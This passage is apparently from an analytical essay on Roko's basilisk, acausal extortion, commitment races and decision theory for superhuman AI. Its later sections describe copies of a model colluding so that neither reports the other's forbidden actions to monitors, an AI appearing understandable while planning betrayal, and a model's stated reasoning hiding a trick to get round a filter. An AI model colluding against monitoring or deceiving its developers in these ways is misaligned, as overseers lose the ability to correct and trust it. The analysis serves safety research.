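Bob is only one of the AIs that people might build. Another could punish everyone who helped Bob, perhaps because it wanted the resources he would have used. If Alice takes both threats seriously, she has a reason to help Bob and a reason not to.

Suppose she thinks there is a 0.10% chance of an AI that will punish her for not helping and a 0.09% chance of one that will punish her equally for helping. Only the difference of 0.01 percentage points gives her a reason to help, and she has to weigh it against what she would give up by helping. If she has underestimated the chance of the second AI by even a quarter, the difference is negative.

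People who worry about the threat answer that the two demands are not equally likely. Almost any AI could achieve more of its goals by existing sooner, so a demand for help is easier to predict than a demand for obstruction. The demand for help is also the more familiar version, so it might be a focal point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Both are fair reasons to doubt that the demands cancel exactly.

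The familiar version still does not settle what Alice should do. Roko's AI wanted people to give their money to reducing threats to humanity's survival, while the AI in later retellings wants people to speed up its creation. Someone who funds research on AI risk might satisfy the first AI but anger the second if that research slows development. How well known a version is also has little effect on which AI people eventually build. Nobody can estimate how much likelier one demand is than another, or which of Alice's actions would favour which AI.

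The possible AIs would all prefer to exist, so they might avoid the conflict by agreeing on a common demand, such as faster AI development. But helping one often makes another less likely, and the AI that does come to exist would have to use its own resources to carry out punishments on behalf of rivals that never did. In his 2010 reply to Roko, reproduced on LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever a blackmailer gained, so the blackmailer would have no motive to threaten anyone.

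Raemon, drawing on Critch, thinks that if distant superintelligences interact at all, each would probably deal with many others under shared norms. He compares humans to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not. The shared norms might forbid extortion, but they might protect only those who can help make them. Raemon says the topic is unsettled, so his argument gives little support to either side.

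Conflicting demands matter only to people who think about them. A person who has heard just one frightening version of the threat may respond to it, and an AI could benefit from her fear. But she is also least able to tell a real threat from a bluff, so the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat.

### Pascal's mugging

Some people accept these objections but still think a tiny chance of a terrible punishment should not be ignored. Their worry resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about expected utility. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow, by magic, with something worth a quintillion (10¹⁸) wallets. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that the stranger will keep this promise. The expected repayment is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1,000 wallets, so it seems he should hand over the wallet.

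A common response is that Pascal has considered only one strange possibility. The stranger might instead be a magician who punishes people for paying. If Pascal has no reason to think this less likely, the two possibilities cancel out.

The comparison is partly right, because both arguments use an enormous outcome to make up for a very low probability, and both single out one story from a great many. But a superhuman AI is much more plausible than a magician. Many researchers expect one within decades, and it would probably have some reason to want an earlier start. Exact cancellation is therefore harder to defend here than in Pascal's case. However, this evidence concerns only whether such an AI will exist and would welcome help. It does not make it more likely that people's choices depend on whether the AI would really punish them, which is the weakest part of the argument.

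The comparison also leaves out a difference between Alice's uncertainty and Bob's. Alice may think there is a 0.1% chance that Bob has a motive to punish her, but Bob would be able to study how people made their decisions and find out whether his policy had affected them. Her uncertainty gives him no reason to punish her just in case.

But Bob could face a Pascal's mugging of his own. If each helper were worth a billion times what Bob loses by punishing someone, a policy of actually punishing people would be worthwhile if it raised compliance by only about one in a billion. He might not be able to rule out an effect that small. But he would also have to consider people who responded to a real threat by trying to prevent his creation. If they outnumbered the extra helpers, P1 would be lower than P0 and punishing would make things worse for him. Bob needs evidence that the effect is positive,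 and the mere possibility that it isn't zero doesn't provide that.

### Which obstacles could weaken

Bluffing has an advantage for any agent that would lose something by punishing, however much the agent knows. More knowledge also would not give the agent a motive to punish someone who will refuse, or comply, whatever it does.

The accuracy requirement could become easier to meet. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that extortion between AIs and humans probably doesn't work, but worries that this argument may no longer apply once AI has been developed. Two AIs that could read each other's code might be able to tell a real threat from a bluff. They might also know which other agents exist and what those agents want, which would remove most of the uncertainty about conflicting demands.

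Engineers with a nearly finished AI and good tools for analyzing it might be able to predict whether it would carry out a threat. They would then be closer to Alice's position in LessWrong's example than anyone is today. But if they predicted that it would punish people, they could choose not to finish it, provided they still controlled the project.

Better tools cannot change how people made decisions before the tools existed. If Alice decides in 2026 from a verbal description of an AI, what engineers learn in 2035 cannot make her decision depend on what the AI is really like. An updateless AI may treat her choice as open, but it can still choose a policy that accounts for how little she knew, and it would gain nothing by punishing her.

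## Would the people threatened have reason to comply?

Alice can choose a policy, just as Bob can. An updateless agent might carry out threats because other people's choices depend on its policy. An updateless target might refuse to give in for the same reason, since the threatener's choices depend on her policy.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares work through this reasoning in the blackmail case described earlier, which they call mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer's program will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay after receiving her letter. For now, assume she predicts perfectly.

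When the letter arrives, a CDT agent treats the program as already running, so it pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent pays for the same reason. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows she can safely blackmail either one. Either agent would do better if it were the kind that refuses, and before any letter arrived, it would pay to bind itself to refusing.

An FDT agent compares what would follow from each answer its procedure could give to the letter:

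- Pay: the blackmailer foresees payment and runs the program, so the agent loses $1,000.
- Refuse: she foresees refusal and never runs it, so the agent loses nothing.

The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter. It also would not want to switch temporarily to CDT, because a decision procedure that made such switches would attract blackmail.

The blackmailer leaves this agent alone out of self-interest. She gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so running the program is worthwhile only if she is more than about 99.9% sure of payment.

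FDT still recommends refusing only if she mistakes refusers for payers less than 0.1% of the time. Below that error rate, the agent refuses even when she has sent the letter by mistake.

The result also requires that the blackmailer decide whether to blackmail someone based on how she predicts they will respond. If she ran the program against everybody, refusing would cost $1,000,000 every time, so an FDT agent would pay.

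### Trades and threats

In his 2010 reply to Roko, which LessWrong's reference page reproduces, Yudkowsky described an "obvious equilibrium" in which agents accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In the same reply, he acknowledged that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT, and the claim remains unproved.

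A proof would have to do more than show that ignoring blackmail is *an* equilibrium. Suppose the blackmailer and the agent each choose one policy for good. With the stakes above, they would receive the following (the blackmailer's result comes first):

| | Agent always pays | Agent always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer always runs the program | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |
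| Blackmailer never runs it | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

The game has two equilibria. In the first, the agent always refuses, so the blackmailer does best never to run the program, and the agent can't do better than $0. In the second, the blackmailer always runs the program, so the agent does best to pay, and the blackmailer can't do better than $1,000. A useful proof would have to show why capable agents would end up in the first rather than the second, and it would need the account of logical dependence that FDT still lacks.

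It would also need a definition that separates threats from offers. Derek Parfit suggested one in 1984. Suppose I say I will do something unless you do as I ask. This is a warning if my doing it would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. Bob's punishment counts as a threat, since it uses up some of his resources.

Unfortunately, so does ordinary hard bargaining. Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to its owner and $100 to a buyer. The owner says she will keep it unless he pays $90. If he offers $80 and she refuses, both are worse off than if she had accepted, but few people would call her ultimatum blackmail.

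We could instead ask what the first party would have done if it had no way to influence the second. The lamp's owner would have kept her lamp, while the blackmailer would have kept quiet. This test gives better answers, but it requires a baseline, which isn't always clear. Suppose an AI cures only the people who helped to build it. It is making an offer if it would otherwise have cured nobody, but a threat if it would otherwise have cured everybody. Two agents that both accept offers and ignore threats could therefore respond to it in opposite ways if they assume different baselines.

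### Which policy comes first?

Parfit also told a story that shows why the order of commitments matters. Two men live on an island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb that could kill them both. He makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other man to work for him. The second man then makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, which ends his slavery because threatening him is now pointless. Parfit notes that the man with the bomb had foolishly failed to threaten to disregard such a change. If he had, the second man would have had no safe way to escape.

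If Alice has already settled on refusing, Bob gains nothing by punishing her. But if Bob has already settled on punishing everyone who refuses, whatever they are like, Alice may do better to help. Alice lives first, but that doesn't determine which of them must adapt to the other, because each can base a policy on a prediction of the other's.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) gives this difficulty its usual name. It is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat it learns about, unless it worries about its reputation. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

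The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Two AIs might likewise commit themselves before they have thought carefully enough to see the danger. Kokotajlo imagines that each decides to punish bullying heavily, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

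For example, suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy. The first can use at most 50 units and the second can use all 100. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 33 for the first and 67 for the second. If each AI has committed itself to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to about 117 units. Each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war over a disagreement they could have settled by talking first.

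One objection is that any competent AI would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would all benefit from thinking for longer, but each has its own reason to commit sooner. Becoming updateless could be a way to commit early, since it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight ruinous wars over them. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could alter its code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and might care less about its reputation. He also points out that people do make such threats and fight such wars where no authority can stop them. He isn't certain the problem is large, but it is enough to show that being updateless does not automatically make an agent safe from threats.

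### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would get into commitment races, and he has proposed a rule for the ultimatum game that avoids them. Suppose he considers an even split of $10 fair, but the other player demands $6, and both get nothing if he refuses. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then receives slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so she gains nothing by demanding more than $5. If she demanded $9, he would agree slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

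The rule costs him some money, since he averages about $3.33 when the other player demands $6. But it is much less destructive than refusing every unfair demand, because they still reach a deal about five times in six if she sincerely believes that $6 is her fair share.

The rule deters only players who adapt to it. Another player could commit to finding out what the rule's follower considers fair and punishing him according to how far it is from her own view. If he then responded to her incentives, he would adopt her idea of fairness. The race would continue over definitions of fairness instead of dollars. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, says he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's rule into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepts that he has described some properties a solution should have without deriving them from first principles.

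A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), proposes that each side choose its demand before it examines the other. Neither could then exploit what it learned, and a mild system of penalties would limit the damage if their demands overlapped.

In the post's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, because each is then 4 points short of its claim and so takes 2 points off the other's 49%. The claims overlap by 2 points, and the result is that 6% of the pie is destroyed, which is wasteful but much less destructive than war.

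Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its rule, under which it gives in to any opponent that made itself immovable before knowing about the exception. If many agents added it, those that made themselves immovable early enough not to know about it would win, and the race would resume. This could happen because the exception seems harmless. It avoids a pointless fight and can't have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about it. The author still thinks the penalties could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

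Other researchers have put more effort into making failed bargaining less harmful. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how parties handle a conflict that leave none of them worse off, however they bargain. For example, two AIs might agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate the resulting war and accept its outcome instead of fighting it. This could prevent much destruction, but it would not determine which side should give way, so it could not establish Yudkowsky's equilibrium.

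### Norms among distant agents

Agents might also avoid such conflicts by following shared norms. Andrew Critch's *acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that civilizations that cannot contact each other would care more about norms that many of them could work out independently than about bargains with one particular partner. Each could reason about what the others would accept, and could refuse to deal with those that broke the norms.

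Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. In one of his examples, a distant civilization should get our consent before invading our surroundings with copies of itself. He doesn't list a norm against extortion, but it would fit with the others, since an extortionist tries to control what happens inside someone else's boundary without their consent.

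Such a norm could weaken Bob's motive by making him lose more each time he punishes someone. In the earlier model, raising his loss per punishment from 1 to 10 raised the compliance rate needed to make punishing worthwhile from 1.1% to about 2%. Other agents' disapproval could have the same effect.

This depends on other agents objecting to what Bob does to *humans*, which they might not. Critch himself strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey automatically. One of his readers asked why distant civilizations would treat us well when we can contribute so little to them. Dai added that many of the agents involved might be misaligned AIs that other civilizations had created by accident. Powerful agents could forbid extortion among themselves and still permit it against weaker outsiders. Bob's lack of a motive is better protection for Alice, because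 it doesn't require anyone else to care about her.

### People without a formal theory

In 2014, *Slate* said that Roko's argument posed no threat to people who did not accept the theories behind it. In a passage that LessWrong's page quotes, the magazine said that someone committed to TDT makes this sort of deal more likely by thinking about it.

Bob needs the unusual theory because he acts after Alice and can't cause her to have helped him. *Slate* wrongly attached it to Alice, who doesn't need it because what she does now can cause Bob to treat her differently later. If she were sure that he would exist and would punish refusal severely, she could have reason to help him under CDT, EDT or common sense. Whichever theory she follows, she is protected by the lack of any good reason to believe that he would punish her.

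We can write her choice as a simple comparison. Let r be the chance that some AI punishes her if she refuses to help, and q the chance that some AI punishes her if she helps. Let L be how bad the punishment would be, and k what helping would cost her. Helping is worthwhile only if

(r − q) × L > k.

Bob has no motive to punish anyone unless people's choices depend on what he would really do, and a rival AI might punish Alice for helping him. So for any given action, nobody has good grounds for saying that r is larger than q. Multiplying a faint hunch by an enormous L could still give Alice a reason to act, but that is Pascal's mugging again, and the same method would make her obey almost any threat she could imagine.

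Her decision theory makes only a small difference:

- If she follows **CDT**, she treats Bob's policy as fixed and makes the comparison above.
- If she follows **EDT**, she may also treat her choice as evidence about other people who think as she does. If she gives in, they probably give in too, which would make such threats more profitable. That is a reason to refuse.
- If she follows **TDT, FDT or UDT**, she can also count the effect of her policy on r. As long as Bob adapts to the people he might threaten, refusing gives him less reason to threaten her.

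A follower of TDT therefore tends to have more reason to refuse than other people, which is roughly the opposite of what *Slate* suggested. In mechanical blackmail, too, agents that follow the two conventional theories are the ones that pay.

*Slate* was more justified in saying that the idea could harm the mental health of people who took it seriously, though most of them seem to be fine. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon reports knowing roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and are not worried about extortion. This is only weak evidence about everyone else, because they are all one person's acquaintances.

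Someone with no decision theory can treat the threat like a chain letter in which breaking the chain is supposed to bring bad luck. Most people throw such letters away, and they don't need to prove first that the curse is impossible or work out what kind of agent they ought to be.

Some people worry that refusing works only if they can precommit to it, and that they lack the willpower. A precommitment is useful when someone expects to be tempted to give in later, as the CDT agent does while it waits for the blackmailer's letter. Alice isn't waiting for a letter. Nobody has sent her a demand, set a deadline or told her where to pay, so she refuses by carrying on with her life.

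Doubt and fear don't undo her refusal either. Even if the story once scared her into giving money, she would also have given it if Bob were bluffing, so her gift is no reason for him to punish anyone.

People may even be lucky that they can't bind themselves completely. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything at the time.

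About once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about these threats. Many of these users respond to each explanation by thinking of another exception. Raemon doubts that more analysis will help them, and points out that if there were a dangerous exception, looking for it would presumably do more harm than good. He suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and something else interesting to think about. If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, he recommends talking to a therapist or asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression.

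## What else depends on the theory a superhuman agent follows?

A superhuman AI might never have a reason to threaten people who lived before it, but it would probably deal with other AIs constantly, and its decision theory could affect whether it cooperates with them. Some people hope that a logical decision theory would lead an AI to reward humanity for creating it. Others have argued that developers need to solve decision theory before they build such a system.

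### Cooperation without communication

In a game based on one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people receive the same letter and must each answer C or D without consulting the others. Answering C earns each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D earns the player who chose it $5. If everyone answers C, each player gets $38 (19 × $2), and if everyone answers D, each gets $5.

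A CDT agent answers D, because that adds $5 whatever the others do. An EDT agent answers C if it expects the others to think as it does, and an FDT agent answers C if all the answers depend on the same reasoning. C can be the better answer even when the link between players is fairly weak. If answering C raises the probability that each of the others answers C by d, it brings an expected gain of 38 × d dollars and costs $5, so C is better when d is above about 13 percentage points.

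People seldom have good evidence that strangers will choose as they do. Kundu and colleagues argue that AI agents often will have such evidence, because many run on the same underlying model or learned from overlapping data, and users tend to pick from the few most capable models. Exact copies are still rare, since two agents that share a model may have different instructions. Kundu and colleagues therefore analyse players who expect each of the others to follow any change of strategy with probability b. When no player expects to gain by changing strategy, the result falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs, where n is the number of players. With b at 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% for two players and at most 62% for 20. In the experiments, language models were also much worse at cooperating on the basis of similarity when there were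 more than two players.

CDT agents can't use similarity as a reason to cooperate, but they can cooperate in other ways. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, and neither has to check that the other is a copy. A CDT agent could have an ordinary causal reason to let such a program play for it, because the opponent reads the program before choosing.

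The choice of theory therefore matters most when agents can't show each other their code or make binding agreements in advance. For example, rival armies would probably keep their AIs' code secret, and civilizations in distant parts of the universe could not exchange code.

If there are many such civilizations, even a small chance that EDT is right might matter. MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent unsure about decision theory should then lean towards EDT. Suppose an agent gives EDT a 1% chance of being right and can do a favour that gives up 1 unit of value. Under EDT, doing the favour is evidence that a million distant agents will each do something worth 1 unit to it. The expected benefit is 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units. Relying heavily on this argument would be risky, because it assumes that an agent can add up value across rival theories, and it favours whichever theory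 implies that the agent's choices have the most influence.

### Which kinds of cooperation people want

Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Caspar Oesterheld, imagines governments using AIs to manage their militaries and asks how these AIs could avoid pointless conflict. AIs that cooperate because they reason alike could help, since they would not need to trust each other's promises or reveal military secrets.

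But cooperation among AIs can harm everyone else. For example, when the two vendors in the Kimi experiment cooperate by holding their prices, their customers pay more.

Anthropic points out a more serious version of this problem. Models disposed towards EDT may be better at cooperating with each other, even without interacting directly, so it may be harder to use them to monitor their own copies. Anthropic also says other agents might find these models easier to cooperate with, which it lists as a benefit.

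An invented example shows how monitoring could fail. Two copies of a model check each other's work, and both are secretly doing something their developer has forbidden. Each copy gets a payoff of 3 if its own violation goes unreported, plus 1 if it reports the other's. Copies that follow CDT both report, because reporting adds 1 whatever the other does, and each ends up with 1. A copy that follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence that the other will choose the same. It expects 3 if it stays silent and 1 if it reports, so neither copy reports the other.

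Having a different company's model do the checking might not be enough. Kundu and colleagues found that models consistently rated themselves as very similar to other models after reading those models' reasoning. The models also cooperated much more consistently when they judged similarity this way than when the similarity score came from a fixed measure.

Following CDT could make AIs safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. The researchers who trained Kimi note that AIs plotting against their developers might find some takeover strategies harder if they followed CDT. They add that CDT agents may also be more likely to fight turf wars with one another, which could destabilize a company's internal security. CDT agents could also collude through bribes or contracts. In the monitoring example, the underlying problem is that both copies want something forbidden. A model that wanted its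 developer to learn of violations would report them under any of these theories.

Developers would presumably want AIs to cooperate when it prevents a war but not when it hides misconduct. Neither EDT nor FDT distinguishes between these cases, so the distinction would have to come from the AIs' values.

### Would an AI repay its creators?

Some people hope that a superhuman AI with a logical decision theory would spare humanity even if it didn't care about people, perhaps leaving them a few stars in return for creating it. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks this misunderstands the theory. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor responds to its choice. If someone fills the opaque box regardless of what the agent chooses, it takes both boxes. Similarly, it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

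Soares imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and people who can decide whether to release it. They would like to let it out only if it will later give them half of the reachable universe. Let r1 be the chance that they release it if it really would pay, and r0 the chance if it wouldn't. Counting the reachable universe as 1, the AI's two policies are worth:

- Pay: r1 × 0.5.
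- Keep everything: r0 × 1.

Paying is better only if r1 is more than twice r0. If people think there is a 50% chance that the AI will pay, they expect a quarter of the universe on average. That sounds better than what the next unaligned AI would give them, so they release it. But if they can't distinguish it from an AI that will betray them, they would release that one too. Then r1 equals r0, and the AI does better by keeping everything. Betrayal might still be better even if people could partly tell the two apart. If they released 90% of the AIs that would pay and 60% of those that wouldn't, paying would be worth 0.45 of the universe to the AI on average, and betrayal 0.6.

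A reward from the AI has the same structure as Bob's threat against Alice, since the AI gains by giving it only if its real policy affects people's choices. In both cases, convincingly appearing to have the policy takes fewer resources than following it. Anyone who fears the threat because an AI would follow a logical decision theory should also take the hope of a reward seriously. Our ignorance about future AIs weakens the case for both.

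The people in Soares's example have an advantage over Alice, because the AI already exists and they can study it. An honest AI would also want them to understand it. But Soares points out that the AI has an even stronger incentive to seem understandable while planning to betray them. It could hide a small component that only a much more capable mind would notice, and cooperate only with minds that found it.

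Current tools give people some insight into an AI's reasoning, but far less than they would need to predict whether it will keep a bargain after it has become far more powerful. Anthropic studied its model Mythos 5 with a program that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one test, the model wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable, while the program described a trick to get around a filter. Anthropic does not treat these descriptions as reliable, and predicting whether an AI will keep a bargain is much harder than catching a trick like this.

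If people could make such predictions, Soares thinks they would hardly need the bargain. They could keep the AI switched off unless it wrote the code for a second AI that they could verify would use 99.9% of the universe for human values and 0.1% for paperclips. The first AI would accept, because 0.1% is better than nothing. Soares may be too quick to assume that verifying a bargain is as hard as building a trustworthy AI. An opponent can prove one fact about FairBot without understanding everything FairBot might do. But programmers designed FairBot to make that proof possible, and nobody knows how to do the same for a large neural network.

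A much smaller concession is harder to dismiss. If the AI had to give up only 1% of the universe and people released 90% of the AIs that would do so, giving it up would be the better policy as long as people released fewer than 89.1% of the AIs that wouldn't. One star system is only about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so for a concession that small, almost any dependence of the AI's release on its policy might seem enough.

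Soares replies that people may well be more likely to release good AIs than bad ones, but the AI would ask whether their decision to release *its own code* depended on what that code would do. After its release, it could examine how they had decided and perhaps see that they had never looked in the right place to tell what it would do. Being sure to within one part in 10²⁴ takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses, which he thinks a superintelligence could collect. He allows that he could be wrong about cases where the AI would give up very little.

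He also considers other ways to make generosity worthwhile for the AI. People could promise that, if they survive with half the universe, they will run many copies of the AI and reward them for generosity with 1% of the universe. The AI would then be unsure whether it was the original or a later copy. But generosity would still be worth only 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 to it, compared with 1 for taking everything. People could instead threaten to make the copies suffer, which might matter to an AI that cared about its own experiences. Soares strongly suspects that an AI with a logical decision theory would ignore such a threat, but this relies on the same unproved claim as Yudkowsky's equilibrium.

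Humanity might survive in some form for other reasons. For example, an AI might store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens willing to buy them. A CDT agent could make that trade too. What happened to the scanned people afterwards would depend on how compassionate the aliens were.

### Do developers have to solve decision theory first?

A 2026 discussion on LessWrong began with the question of why the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had treated decision theory as a problem to solve before anyone built a superhuman AI. In its early years, the institute imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself and replace most of its flawed parts. It seemed odd to expect the AI to repair everything except its decision theory.

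Wei Dai described the concern as a risk of catastrophe, since an AI with the wrong decision theory might give in to acausal threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Self-improvement might not help. Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that son-of-CDT, the theory a CDT agent would adopt if it could modify itself, inherits CDT's weakness against hard bargainers. He concluded that CDT was unsuitable for ambitious projects, such as an AI meant to act on what all of humanity would want on reflection.

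He thought the first powerful AI should instead do one limited task that would stop another team from destroying the world with an unaligned AI three months later. Developers could plausibly use CDT for this if the AI thought only about things nearby in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely rewrite itself. They would still need to understand the better theory to know which restrictions to impose. He compared them to a programmer who uses a simple sorting method because it is easier to debug, and whose choice we should trust more if she also understands the faster method she rejected.

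In an argument with Yudkowsky, Michael Cohen put the chance of a good outcome from an aligned superintelligence that follows causal decision theory above 99%. He thought an AI project succeeds only if it can prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. Once developers know how to do that, he argued, they gain nothing from using a different decision theory, so he wanted researchers to work on other problems, such as how to give an AI goals about the outside world.

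Cohen's argument is persuasive about rivals on Earth, but it does not cover agents beyond the AI's reach, such as distant civilizations, whose importance is disputed. It also assumes that the AI is already aligned, which is a much harder problem. Cohen and Yudkowsky disagree less about the first powerful AI than they seem to, since both would accept CDT for it under some conditions.

Participants in the 2026 discussion disagreed about whether capable AIs would end up with the same theory anyway. One thought decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, because CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents. Another compared them to the starting beliefs of two people who then learn from the same evidence and usually come to agree, unless one of them ruled out the truth from the start. Which comparison is better depends on whether an AI picks its next theory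 by the standards of its current one or by philosophical argument.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, gives a different reason for the research. CDT and EDT lead to such strange choices in some cases that he suspects people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, and clearing that up might help them understand AI systems in general. He says the main worry was never that developers would mistakenly build CDT into an AI, and he doesn't mind if good reasoning arises in one by accident. His reason supports studying decision theory, but it doesn't imply that anyone must finish this research before building a superhuman AI.

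Dai would rather leave the problem to the AI, because any theory that people choose now may have flaws that others could exploit. But he thinks the AI should first use its superhuman computing power only for philosophy, until that work shows that it is safe to rely on a particular decision theory. He worries less that the AI will settle on CDT than that it will make a subtler mistake. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long, which would give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic and predicts that an aligned superintelligence will deal with this danger before it runs any large simulations.

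In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to leaving philosophical questions to an AI at all. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because people don't know which procedure would give the right answer, and that anyone who did know could probably find the answer with little computing power. He compared the plan to running a program that supposedly needs a thousand years of computer time to solve the problem of free will, and argued that we would have no reason to believe its answer.

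That objection is strongest against a program whose author must specify the method in advance. Today's models learned to discuss philosophy from human writing, without anyone defining how philosophy works. But developers still need to know whether a model's conclusions are any good, and the Kimi experiment suggests that a model's conclusions about decision theory could merely reflect how people trained it.

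One participant in the 2026 discussion suggested a compromise in which developers build AIs that avoid acting on any decision theory humans might reject after reflection, and that help humans think the question through. This would make finding the right theory less urgent, because people could still correct a mistake. The compromise would be harder to maintain if a rival AI were already making commitments, since an AI that waited for humans to decide might have to bargain on the rival's terms.
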